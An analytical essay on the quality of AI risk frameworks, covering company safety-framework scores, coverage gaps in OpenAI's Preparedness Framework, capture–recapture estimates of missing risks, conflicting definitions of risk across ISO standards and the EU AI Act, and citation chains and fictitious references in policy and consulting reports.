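Most companies scored close to zero on having a procedure for finding unknown risks, which is the most important omission here. They concentrate on categories chosen in advance, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A short list can be adequate if the company has a way to add to it, but otherwise its gaps may remain indefinitely.

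Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept. Many thresholds rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. For loss of control over AI systems, companies mostly describe research they hope to do rather than safeguards. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit.

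Anthropic's score of 34% reflects which commitments appear in its document, not how safe the company is. Stelling and colleagues didn't assess whether the commitments were good or whether the company kept them, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. The criteria come from a framework by Campos and colleagues, and Siméon Campos also co-authored the evaluation, so SaferAI partly measured companies against its own idea of good practice. That framework borrows from aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their own frameworks. The scores apply only to the versions assessed, and Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments in later versions without a clear justification.

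*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) compares the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework with MIT's 24 risk subdomains. OpenAI prioritizes three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Coggins and colleagues conclude that OpenAI gives low priority to evaluating 21 of the 24 subdomains.

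Their table shows more coverage than that figure does. OpenAI asks for some evaluation in three subdomains, some research in three more, and neither in the remaining 18. Even the three evaluated subdomains are only partly covered. For example, cyberattacks and weapons counts as evaluated, although OpenAI doesn't ask for tests of whether a model could help develop autonomous weapons or high explosives. One could fairly report coverage as three subdomains or six, depending on whether research counts.

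OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers capabilities whose harms are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instant or irreversible. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI describes the framework as one of several parts of its safety work and never presented it as a list of all AI risks. Leaving out unfair discrimination is consistent with that purpose, so I would not call it a defect.

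Power centralisation is harder to dismiss because the experts in the Delphi survey put its chance of causing catastrophic harm at 18%, and it could well be irreversible. But it would probably develop gradually, through many products and companies, so testing one model before release would reveal little about it. That gives OpenAI a reason to leave it out of this document, but somebody still needs to assess it.

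Coggins and colleagues also object that OpenAI's framework doesn't "demand" evaluation of any risk, because the chief executive can bypass the process. They use "demand" to mean a requirement that nobody can bypass. Few voluntary company policies could meet that standard, so the criticism applies to self-regulation in general more than to OpenAI's choice of categories.

### Estimating what every list has missed

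A completeness check can't find a risk that is also missing from the outside list. Given two lists, capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, estimates how many items are missing from both.

Suppose a biologist catches n1 fish, marks them and puts them back. Later she catches n2 fish and finds that m have marks. If the second catch is a fair sample, the marked share of the catch (m / n2) should be about the same as the marked share of the whole lake (n1 / N). Rearranging gives the total:

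N = n1 × n2 / m

For example, if two lists of 14 and 12 risks have 8 in common, the formula gives 14 × 12 / 8 = 21 risks in all. Together the lists name 18 different risks (14 + 12 − 8), so about three are on neither.

The formula assumes that the lists are independent. Suppose four of the eight shared risks are on the shorter list only because they were copied from the longer one. Without those four, the shorter list has eight risks, four of which are also on the longer list. The estimated total becomes 14 × 8 / 4 = 28. The two lists still name 18 risks between them, so the estimated number missing rises from three to ten. The copying had lowered the estimate by increasing the overlap between the lists.

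The estimate of 28 may itself be too high. If the authors would have thought of two of the copied risks anyway, their independent list would have had ten items, six of them shared, and the estimate would be about 23. Even if a footnote shows that they copied a risk, it doesn't show whether they would have found it on their own.

The method has other assumptions, and AI risk lists break most of them.

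The estimate assumes that every risk has the same chance of being listed. But well-known risks tend to appear on both lists and obscure ones on neither, which makes the estimate too low. The 2025 update by Slattery and colleagues gives the share of documents that mention each of MIT's 24 subdomains. Based on those shares, two frameworks picked at random would mention about 8.5 subdomains each and have about 3.6 in common. The formula then gives 8.5² / 3.6, or about 20, which is about four too low solely because some subdomains are mentioned more often than others.

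The estimate assumes that the lists have been matched correctly. If different wording hides two of the eight matches in the example, m falls to 6 and the estimate rises by seven, to 28. This increase looks the same as one caused by correcting for copying, but it has nothing to do with missing risks.

Comparing two lists to find missing categories assumes that the set of risks didn't change between them. A list from 2022 and a list from 2026 may differ because agents became common in between, not because either list was incomplete when it was written.

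Comparing two lists to find missing categories assumes that they have the same scope and level of detail. This assumption fails when one list covers generative AI and the other covers all AI, or when one has a single entry for privacy and the other has three.

Chance also affects the estimate when lists are this short. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small samples, gives 20.7 for the original lists, with a standard error of about 2.4. After removing the copied items, it gives 26, with a standard error of 6. I'd use capture–recapture to warn that two similar lists may still leave out a lot, not to estimate how much.

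### Removing a category on purpose

Authors sometimes remove a category deliberately. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk framework.

The White House's AI Action Plan defends the change by arguing that government policy should not interfere with free expression, and that the AI systems the government buys should reflect truth and not a social agenda. Part of this argument deserves to be taken seriously, because people disagree about what counts as misinformation, and a company that wants to please its regulator might suppress lawful speech to be safe.

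The main objection to removing a category from a framework is that the harm remains. False information was among the five most severe risks in the survey by Saeri and colleagues. Environmental harm was one of only five risks for which the experts still saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophe after cost-effective mitigation. These are rough opinions, but they are a reason to keep checking for both harms. A government that objects to how companies respond to misinformation could change the advice and keep the category.

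How much a checklist would lose depends on what NIST changes in its revision, which was still unfinished in August 2026. In the 2023 framework, diversity, equity and inclusion appears in guidance about the workforce that manages AI risks, so deleting those references would change a process more than a category of harm. The 2024 Profile has categories for environmental impacts and information integrity, but the instruction names the framework, not the Profile. The Profile also has a separate category for confabulation, when a model confidently states something false, so a company would still have a reason to test whether its chatbot makes things up if the information integrity category were removed.

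If NIST applies the changes to the Profile, completeness checks against it will become easier to pass. A taxonomy with no place for environmental harm fails on that item today but would pass once the item is removed. Capture–recapture estimates would change too. If both authors in the earlier example delete the same two shared risks, their lists shrink to 12 and 10, with 6 in common. The estimated total falls from 21 to 20, even though the actual number of risks hasn't changed.

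Companies also remove categories. OpenAI rated its o1 model "Medium" risk for persuasion, but persuasion isn't one of the three priorities in its April 2025 framework. OpenAI states in that version's change log that it will handle persuasion risks outside the framework, but an auditor who copies only the list of priorities into a checklist would not notice the removal. Auditors can catch such removals by keeping dated copies of the lists they rely on and checking completeness against both old and new versions.

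## Terms with conflicting or missing definitions

Two frameworks can define the same term differently, and "risk" itself causes the most trouble. If they define a shared category differently, a coverage map will still record a match, and the difference will show up only when two assessors write reports on the same system.

### Whose risk?

ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". Article 3(2) of the EU AI Act defines it as the combination of "the probability of an occurrence of harm" and its severity. Golpayegani and colleagues point out that an effect in ISO's sense can be good or bad, while the Act covers only harm. The objectives in ISO's definition are also an organisation's, while the Act deals with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

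In a hypothetical example, a company uses an AI system to choose which of 2,000 applicants to interview. Three hundred applicants are over 50. The system scores that group too low, so 40 of them miss an interview they should have had.

An assessor who uses ISO's definition starts from the company's objectives, such as filling posts cheaply and staying out of court. She estimates a 2% chance of losing a discrimination case at a cost of €200,000, so the expected loss is €4,000. She can also count the €60,000 of recruiters' time that the system saves as a positive effect, and she records a low risk.

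An assessor who uses the Act's definition considers the harm to applicants and leaves out the recruiters' time. Each applicant over 50 has about a 13% chance (40 in 300) of losing an interview because of age, and discrimination infringes a fundamental right, so the assessor records a serious risk.

| | Risk to the company | Risk to applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Losing a discrimination case | Missing an interview because of age |
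| Probability | 2% | 13% for each applicant over 50 |
| Severity | €200,000 | Loss of a fair chance at a job |
| Possible remedies | Insurance, better lawyers, correcting the scores | Correcting the scores |

The company can lower its own risk by buying insurance. Its risk is also lower if applicants never find out why the system rejected them, but neither of these helps the applicants.

A company using ISO 31000's definition of risk can still account for harm to applicants by making fair treatment one of its objectives. ISO/IEC 42001 encourages this. As Dhiman notes, it requires an impact assessment for systems that could greatly affect individuals, groups or society. But ISO 31000's definition lets the company choose its objectives, so a risk register that never mentions applicants can be consistent with that definition.

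The disagreement also exists within ISO. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the guide for writing safety standards, defines risk much as the Act does. It comes from the product safety tradition, while ISO 31000 comes from the tradition of managing organisations.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses a third definition, "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence". It doesn't specify who is affected or require an estimate of probability. That suits a catalogue compiled from many documents, but an assessor couldn't use the definition to rate a hiring system.

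### How European standards bodies responded

European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request to support EU laws. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. If a harmonised standard used ISO 31000's definition of risk, a company could gain that presumption by managing the risks to itself.

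In 2024, researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, warned in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* that existing international work tends to protect the objectives of organisations using AI, which differs fundamentally from addressing risks to individuals. They recommended EU product-safety standards as a reference, with additions for fundamental rights. These were the researchers' own views and not necessarily the Commission's.

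CEN and CENELEC's Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), the European committee responsible for the standards, took the product-safety approach. CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026) gives risk the same two components as the Act. Its scope clause adds that the document is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations".

The definition of risk management also changed. ISO 31000 defines it as "coordinated activities to direct and control an organisation with regard to risk", which *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* quotes. JTC 21 instead adapted a definition from a guide for medical-device standards, in which people analyse, evaluate, control and monitor risk, and extended it to the whole life of an AI system. The new definition is therefore about managing the system rather than the organisation. JTC 21 covers ISO 31000 in a one-page annex.

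Companies can't rely on the draft yet. DIN, the German standards body, was collecting comments on it until 11 November 2026, according to its *AI Risk Management* (2026) page. JTC 21 is also preparing a guide to its standards that will include an overview of key terms, but StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes the guide as purely informative.

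ISO/IEC 42001 won't fill the gap, because CEN and CENELEC do not intend to harmonise it under the Act. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), that was their position in February 2026, when they were preparing to adopt it as a European standard. JTC 21's own candidate on quality management, prEN 18286, had just failed to win enough votes and had drawn 1,288 comments. Golpayegani and colleagues, however, call ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 42001 strong contenders for harmonisation, which could lead a reader to prepare for the wrong standard.

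Their paper offers a practical way to work around the mismatch. Its machine-readable vocabulary for AI risks defines a "consequence" as an effect on objectives and an "impact" as an effect on individuals, groups, society or the environment. An assessor of the hiring system would enter the lost court case as a consequence and the missed interviews as an impact, and a reader could see at once if either was missing.

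### Other terms that change meaning

Even documents about AI define "risk management" differently. The MIT AI Risk Initiative collected several definitions. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a process of identifying, evaluating, mitigating and monitoring risks. Campos and colleagues, whose framework SaferAI used to score AI companies, also want a company to decide how much risk it will tolerate and to derive its safeguards from that limit. A company that does everything in the Safety Report's definition but never sets a limit meets the first definition and only part of the second. It can still truthfully answer yes if the only question on a checklist is "Do you have a risk management process?"

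The MIT group had the same difficulty with its own definition. It put 125 of its 831 countermeasures under risk management, including measures as different as reviewing a laboratory's safety framework and updating the checks a company makes before buying generative AI. The group warns that an organisation could do almost anything about AI risks and claim to be practising risk management.

A broad term can obscure whether a system was red teamed. MIT's draft taxonomy puts red teaming under "Testing & Auditing", together with benchmarks, internal and external audits, and rewards for reporting bugs. This is reasonable for a catalogue, but on a checklist, a company could tick "testing and auditing" after running a standard benchmark, and a customer might assume someone had tried to break the system. The MIT group is considering splitting the category, for example by who does the testing or what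 they test for.

"Systemic" can make a finding sound bigger than it is. In the EU AI Act, a systemic risk comes from the most capable general-purpose models and has large effects that can spread widely. Galdon Clavell and colleagues use "systemic" when several checks of one risk in one system give poor results. A small company's chatbot can therefore have a systemic privacy problem in an Eticas report without posing a systemic risk under the Act.

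Two EU laws also define "safety component" differently, and the term helps determine whether an AI system is high-risk. The 2024 text of the AI Act covers a component that performs a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people or property. The Machinery Regulation requires both a safety function and a danger from failure, along with other conditions. Software that sets the speed of a conveyor belt may have no safety function, but a fault in it could injure someone, so it could fit the AI Act's definition but not the Machinery Regulation's. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) point out in *Self-Service or Not?* that an engineer who knows one definition may misread the other law without noticing.

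In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on what counts as an AI system. The guidelines exclude some systems because of their "limited capacity" to analyse patterns and adjust their output, but don't define how limited that capacity has to be. A company with a simple statistical model may still not know whether the EU AI Act applies to it.

### How a label changes a severity rating

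The earlier example of leaked personal data shows how a definition can change a measured rate. GPT-4-0314 revealed email addresses in 51% of trials when the prompt included one example of a model doing so. The model is old, so the rate only illustrates the method.

Eticas gives that rate a severity of 4 because the addresses were in the prompt, which makes the leak "disclosure". If they had come from the training data, the leak would count as "memorisation" and the severity would be 5. Severity 5 starts at 30% for memorisation and at 60% for disclosure, so the label changes the severity of any rate from 30% up to 60%.

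In the full example, the overall grade would be E under either label, because the worst rate, 84%, is above both thresholds. But if the auditor had stopped after one example in the prompt, the worst severity would be 4 for disclosure and 5 for memorisation, and only a 5 guarantees the lowest grade.

Eticas justifies the two scales on the grounds that people have some awareness of what they typed in themselves, but this reason is weaker when a company supplies the data. For example, a support chatbot might leak old customer emails. The leak counts as disclosure if the software looked up the emails and added them to the prompt, but as memorisation if the company trained the model on them. The customers are equally unaware in both cases, so the more lenient scale for disclosure is hard to justify here.

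The leakage rate also depends on how the auditor groups personal data. Eticas calculates a separate rate for each type, because pooling can hide the worst one. If a model revealed memorised email addresses in 51% of trials and phone numbers in 5%, an auditor who pooled equal numbers of trials would report 28%, just below the threshold for severity 5. If an audit report gives only "leakage: 28%", readers can't tell whether types were pooled or what the separate rates were.

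### Do people classify the same system alike?

The AI Act sorts systems into four levels: prohibited, high-risk, subject to transparency duties, and low-risk. A system's level determines what its provider has to do, so it matters whether different people would assign it the same level.

The early studies used drafts of the Act and are now mainly of historical interest. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) rated 18% of a sample of systems as high-risk and 42% as low-risk but could not classify the other 40%, so the true share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* acknowledges that some of the doubt came from missing information about the systems, not from the law. The 2023 analysis also predates a provision in Article 6(3) that exempts some systems on the high-risk lists.

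Professional background affected how people classified AI systems. In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023), only the computer scientists on the team recognised some cases as high-risk, and only the legal scholar recognised others. Hanif (2023), in *Enhancing AI Systems Classification Framework*, came closest to a direct test of agreement, asking 16 people to classify AI systems using the draft Act alone and then using a decision tree. The tree improved accuracy and consistency slightly. Legal experts agreed with one another more than the other participants did, but both groups struggled with cases that weren't obvious. The sample was small, and the law has changed since.

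Schnitzer and colleagues used the final text to build an online questionnaire that assigns a risk level to an AI system. At one large industrial company, 78 employees used it to classify their own systems, and the researchers watched 11 of these employees do so. When asked about prohibited practices, several considered how somebody might misuse the system instead of its intended use, which often led to a wrong classification. Only half of those who later gave feedback felt confident classifying a system with the questionnaire alone.

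The other 67 participants worked unobserved, and 21 of them reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine mentioned the question of whether another EU law requires an outside body to check the product. An employee may need to know the details of about 20 other laws to answer it. The participants opened the definitions and the worked examples most often. This is good evidence about where people go wrong, but each person classified a different system, so the study can't show how often two people would agree.

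The largest recent study is appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), which covers 628 German AI startups. A language model classified 2,451 uses of AI from public descriptions, and legal experts reviewed the results. The institute couldn't reach a conclusion for 69 startups and rated 25.4% of the other 559 as high-risk. It concluded that the Commission's 2021 estimate of 5% to 15% doesn't hold for German startups.

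However, the two figures count different things, so "the share that is high-risk" also needs a definition. The Commission estimated the share of AI applications that are high-risk, while the institute classified each startup by its riskiest use. The startups averaged about four uses each. If every use had an independent 7% chance of being high-risk, about 25% of startups would have at least one high-risk use (1 − 0.93⁴). Uses within one startup probably resemble one another, so the share of high-risk uses may well be above 7%. Still, the startup figure alone doesn't contradict the Commission's estimate.

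Evidence about the Act's requirements is consistent with the early studies of systems. The four raters in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* agreed most on duties to produce documents and least on which requirements concern risks specific to AI, a question that required more expert judgement. Because the raters shared a professional background, their agreement shows that they judged alike, but not that they interpreted the law correctly.

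None of these newer studies had several people independently classify the same systems under the final Act, so a company that gets a classification from one consultant has little evidence about whether another would agree.

The Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems may help. It published a draft in May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. One disputed question is whether a general tool such as ChatGPT is high-risk merely because someone could use it for a purpose on the high-risk list. According to *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026), business groups said the draft left legal uncertainties and could cover too many systems, though these groups have an interest in a narrow category. Even the final guidelines won't settle every dispute, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (DLA Piper,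 2026).

### Why some wording is open on purpose

A document that covers many sectors can't define everything precisely. An accuracy threshold that suits software for reading X-rays would make little sense for software that sorts job applications. The JRC researchers accept that a general standard may not be able to set accuracy measures and thresholds for every high-risk system. NIST wrote its risk management framework in terms of outcomes so that it would stay usable as the technology changed. Precise lists also have problems, and Dhiman cites critics who consider the Act's categories static and poorly suited to general-purpose AI.

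JTC 21's draft requires each provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify a level, which makes results hard to compare. Suppose companies A and B sell hiring tools that each wrongly reject 8% of qualified applicants. A has set its limit at 5% and B at 10%. A has to improve its tool, while B can declare its remaining risk acceptable. A customer who sees only the verdicts would choose B, although its tool is no more accurate and its limit is looser.

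Part of this problem is avoidable. The JRC researchers want standards to specify how a provider should choose its measures and thresholds and document the evidence, even where the standard can't supply the numbers. If A and B both had to publish the 8% error rate, their definition of "qualified" and their limits, the customer could see that the tools performed alike. The standard could still let X-ray experts set the limit for X-ray software.

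## Citation chains between frameworks

Risk frameworks usually reuse categories, definitions and figures from earlier documents, and can repeat the defects in them. In a citation chain, each document takes a claim, category or method from the one before.

### How material passes from one document to another

The simplest route from one framework to another is direct copying. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) offers a starter set of risks for people who assess language models. The paper took names and descriptions from 13 earlier works and merged the ones that looked alike.

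Reviews such as the MIT AI Risk Repository pool many lists. If several lists come from the same research group, the review counts that group's ideas several times.

Standards bodies have a more formal method, the normative reference, which makes another document necessary for applying the standard. ISO/IEC 42001 takes its AI vocabulary from ISO/IEC 22989:2022 in this way. By convention, a reference with a year means that edition only, so it can keep an error in force after a newer edition has fixed it. A reference without a year means the latest edition, which can change what a standard requires without anyone editing the standard.

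People also keep using an old edition after its publisher has changed it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025) in October 2025 and edited its references that December and again in January 2026. The change log on page 87 describes both edits only as "References edited", so someone who cited the October version can't tell from the log whether the changes affect them.

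Even a formal retraction may not reach everyone. *Propagation of errors in citation networks* follows a paper on cell death published in *Nature* in December 2012 and retracted in February 2014. In September 2015, the senior author's website still listed the paper without mentioning the retraction. The US National Institutes of Health had advertised an invention based on the paper, and the study found no withdrawal of that notice. Two later papers suggested that the result might be right, so a retraction doesn't prove a claim false.

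### One chain, from 2021 to 2026

In December 2021, Weidinger and colleagues published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, which sorts risks from a wide range of sources into six areas. They published related taxonomies in 2022 and 2023.

The MIT repository's domains started from the 2022 version and kept most of its structure. On page 23 of the 2025 update of their paper, Slattery and colleagues say they chose it because it and related works were among the most cited in their review, its categories were among the most comprehensive, and it had gone through several revisions.

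| Weidinger and colleagues, 2022 | MIT repository |
|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Discrimination & toxicity |
| Information hazards | Privacy & security |
| Misinformation harms | Misinformation |
| Malicious uses | Malicious actors & misuse |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Human-computer interaction |
| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Socioeconomic & environmental harms |
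| No equivalent | AI system safety, failures & limitations |

The overlap between misinformation and malicious use, described earlier, also comes from Weidinger's categories. Slattery and colleagues acknowledged the overlap when they borrowed the categories, but Saeri and colleagues later reused the MIT subdomains without repeating the warning.

The MIT repository includes the 2021, 2022 and 2023 papers as three of its 74 documents. The first two each cover 13 of the 24 subdomains and the third covers 15, while the average document covers 8. Their higher coverage is partly circular, because MIT built the 24 subdomains by extending Weidinger's categories. The 2021 and 2022 papers entirely miss only one domain, which is the one MIT added.

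The triple counting has a modest effect on the repository's statistics. In MIT's coding, 12 documents mention unequal performance across groups, and three of those are from Weidinger's group. Counting her group once would leave ten. I worry more about rarely mentioned risks such as AI welfare, which appears in only two documents. Risto Uuk, the first author of one of them, also co-authored the repository.

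Slattery and colleagues guarded against plain copies by excluding documents that only discussed other people's frameworks. But their search still favoured documents related to those they already had. They found 13 of the first 43 documents by following citations forwards and backwards, and later they asked people who had written included documents to suggest more.

The chain continues with *Safety Nudges* (September 2026), a paper on warning chatbot users about risks during a conversation. It compares its categories with Weidinger's and finds them similar, but leaves out harms such as environmental damage, which nobody can establish from a single conversation. The similarity alone doesn't show copying, because two groups can notice the same problems independently.

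I know of no published citation network of AI risk frameworks, so it is hard to say how typical this chain is. *Toward Effective AI Governance* (Ribeiro, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It reviews nine earlier reviews and lists the EU AI Act and NIST's framework among the most cited, but this doesn't show which frameworks borrowed from each other or what they borrowed.

### Greenberg's study of a medical claim

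The best-known method for tracing such chains comes from medicine. Steven Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard Medical School, studied a belief about the muscle disease inclusion body myositis. Many papers stated that β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, builds up in patients' muscle fibres and injures them.

For *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) searched 766 papers and found 242 that discussed the claim. He copied out every relevant statement and the 675 citations behind them. He recorded which papers contained original data and whether each citation supported the claim, criticised it or was neutral. A colleague checked the extraction for 17% of the papers. Greenberg then linked the papers into a network and counted every citation path, or route from one paper to another through citations.

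Four of the most influential papers had original data supporting the claim. All four came from one laboratory, and two probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of these, all from independent laboratories, 28 of 35 patients had no affected fibres, and the other seven had five or fewer in samples that typically contain thousands. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers.

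Personal rivalry doesn't explain the gap, because the laboratory that wrote the four supportive papers also wrote two of the critical ones. Its members left one of those two uncited in all their later work, although they cited other original data on β amyloid 104 times.

Greenberg named several distortions:

- Citation bias means ignoring papers that conflict with the claim.
- Amplification means citing papers that have no data on the claim, so that support seems to grow. Four reviews by one research group carried 95% of all the citation paths.
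- Citation diversion means citing a paper but changing its meaning. Three papers cited a study as confirmation, although it had found no β amyloid or its precursor in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Within ten years those three citations had led to 7,848 supportive paths.
- Citation transmutation turns a hypothesis into a fact through citation alone. A paper suggests that something "may" happen early in the disease, and a later paper cites it as showing that it does.
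- A dead end citation leads to a paper that doesn't address the claim. This was true of 9 of the 37 citations for a related claim about timing.
- Back door invention means repeatedly presenting abstracts as full, peer-reviewed papers.
- Title invention means announcing an experimental result in a title when the paper reports no such experiment.

To test how much citation bias mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the critical evidence available at the time. Five of the six critical papers then became authorities too. He also found bias or invention in eight of the nine successful grant proposals he received, out of 27 he had requested.

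The citation counts are a better guide than the path counts, which make the growth look more dramatic than it is. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. A new paper that cites one well-connected review gains all of that review's paths, so the total rises sharply even if little changes. Greenberg also studied only one claim, did no experiments to test it, and acknowledged that people can reasonably interpret the same text differently.

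Researchers have found similar patterns in medicine and irrigation research. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a citation network built from 51 follow-up studies of surgery to remove cancer that has spread to the lungs. Those studies and the ones they cited mostly cited one another, while a paper that questioned the operation received two citations. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* applies path analysis to 764 documents on food and 2,926 on water. It calculates the share of citation paths that end in a document that either doesn't make the claim or makes it without citing a source. A reviewer could use the same measure on an AI framework.

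### Ten frameworks with two original sources

Suppose ten frameworks, A to J, all state that about 30% of company chatbots leak customer data. Source P is a survey in which 12 of 40 companies reported a leak. Source Q is an opinion article whose author guesses that "perhaps a third" of chatbots leak.

| Framework | What it cites for the claim | Paths to P or Q |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | P | 1 each |
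| C | Q | 1 |
| D, a review | A, B and C | 3 |
| E, F, G and H | D | 3 each |
| I | E and F | 6 |
| J | G and H | 6 |

The 14 citations form 30 paths. Seven frameworks (D to J) cite only other frameworks, a pattern called amplification. Of the 30 paths, 27 pass through D, so an auditor short of time should check D first.

The next step is to read P and Q. P counted companies that reported any leak, not chatbots that leak, so A and B changed its meaning (diversion). Q gave only a guess, which C stated as fact (transmutation). A search for other data then finds source R, which none of the ten frameworks cites. R tested 200 chatbots, and 8 of them (4%) leaked.

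A reader who counts frameworks sees ten in agreement. Only P has any data behind the claim, and that data measures something else.

Some arithmetic shows how much shared ancestry matters. Suppose an independent source would support a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 40% of the time. Each such source then doubles the odds that the claim is true:

Odds after the evidence = odds before × 2 × 2 × ... (once for each independent source)

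If a claim starts at even odds and each independent source doubles them, ten sources would raise the odds to 1,024 to 1. Two sources, P and Q, would raise them to only 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If Q is a guess and adds nothing, P alone gives 2 to 1, or 67%. A framework that copies the claim without checking would repeat it whether it was true or false, so it doesn't change the odds.

Copying hides missing risks in much the same way, because it lowers the capture–recapture estimates described earlier.

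### When borrowing is sound

A copied claim can still add something if the person copying it checks the source. Checking P while writing D would have shown that P counted companies. But rereading P can't fix a survey of 40 companies. Someone has to collect new data or find R.

Unlike factual claims, categories aren't true or false. Two frameworks that both have a category called "privacy" are easier to compare than two that invent their own names, but a borrowed category may fit its new use poorly. Weidinger's categories covered only language models, but Slattery and colleagues revised them, so the borrowing was sound. Borrowed numerical thresholds, such as the four-fifths rule that AI auditors took from US hiring guidance, need the same care.

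Risk Cards is stricter, with cards only for risks that have a documentable harm. It leaves out risks that earlier papers mentioned without substantiating. This stops speculation from becoming established through repetition. It also excludes real risks that haven't hurt anyone yet, so the approach suits an assessment of today's chatbots better than a catalogue of possible catastrophes.

For *Safety Nudges*, three annotators applied the list to 100 real chatbot conversations. They marked 111 problems and labeled only four of them "other". The categories covered nearly everything they noticed, but this test can't reveal problems that all three missed.

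Slattery and colleagues chose both of their starting taxonomies partly because other researchers had cited them often. That is reasonable if citations reflect quality, but each new use makes a popular list more popular. Greenberg calls one form of this an information cascade, in which people follow the prevailing view instead of relying on their own knowledge.

### References that do not exist

In 2025 and 2026, two public bodies and a large consulting firm published documents with incorrect references, some of which did not lead to any real source. These are worse than dead-end citations, which at least lead to a real paper.

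South Africa's government published its draft national AI policy for comment on 10 April 2026. About two weeks later, the news outlet News24 discovered that several of the academic journals cited in the draft were fictitious, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026), which attributes the fictitious journals to AI. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, confirmed "various fictitious sources" and announced the draft's withdrawal on 26 April, according to *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) from the government news agency SAnews. These descriptions of how many sources were fictitious are less precise than the counts for the other two cases.

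The government formally withdrew the whole draft on 12 June instead of correcting individual references. *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (Whitehead, 2026) takes its title from Malatsi's later explanation and reports that the new draft had slipped to March 2027. *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in November the officials rewriting the draft told a parliamentary committee they had no mandate to brief its members.

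KPMG's report was about customer experience and AI agents, so it wasn't a risk framework, but clients may rely on it when they decide how to use AI. The firm published it in October 2025, and GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, published its criticism on 12 June 2026. Going Concern's *KPMG Redefines Excellence in the Age of AI* gives GPTZero's breakdown of the 45 citations:

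- Five pointed accurately to real sources.
- Twenty-eight had reworded titles or invented details for a real source.
- Twelve were too vague or flawed for GPTZero to tell.

Of the 40 defective citations, at most 12 may refer to sources that do not exist, so it would be wrong to report 40 nonexistent sources.

GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but the *Financial Times* verified them, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*. The text was wrong as well as the citations. The bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed what KPMG had written about their use of AI. KPMG withdrew the report and began an investigation, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. How much AI contributed remains unconfirmed, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident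 1563* (2026).

Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university of applied sciences, tried the links in two reports from October and November 2025 by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and found that many didn't work. In one report, 26 of 492 footnotes (about 5%) were incorrect, according to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, which takes the figure from *Der Spiegel*.

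A dead link can mean that a website has moved, so the researchers looked for other signs. One supposed Microsoft address contained "APT29", a name for a Russian hacking group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard. ENISA admitted "human errors" and said it had allowed AI to make minor editorial revisions. Christian Dietrich, one of the researchers, said one click would have been enough to catch the errors.

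ENISA's brief correction log makes it harder to limit the spread of errors. On page 6 of the October report, Boutemeur and colleagues write that AI-supported phishing "reportedly" made up more than 80% of observed social engineering worldwide by early 2025. People put striking figures like this in risk registers. Anyone who copied it without "reportedly" would present a second-hand claim as fact, and they couldn't tell from the log whether ENISA had since changed the source.

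I have found no documented case of a false reference from these documents reaching a later framework or an audit. Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, warns in The Decoder's article of "secondary hallucinations", which spread when people and AI systems reuse reports from trusted firms. His warning is plausible but remains a prediction. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist, because to find one, someone would have to trace the claims as Greenberg did.

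There was also less time to copy from South Africa's draft than from KPMG's report. The draft was public for about two weeks before News24 exposed it, while the report was available for more than seven months before GPTZero published its findings.

Academic papers could be another way for citation errors to enter frameworks. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, writes that GPTZero also reported more than 100 invented citations in papers accepted by the conference. Framework authors draw on such literature, and the MIT repository includes 26 preprints and 8 conference papers.

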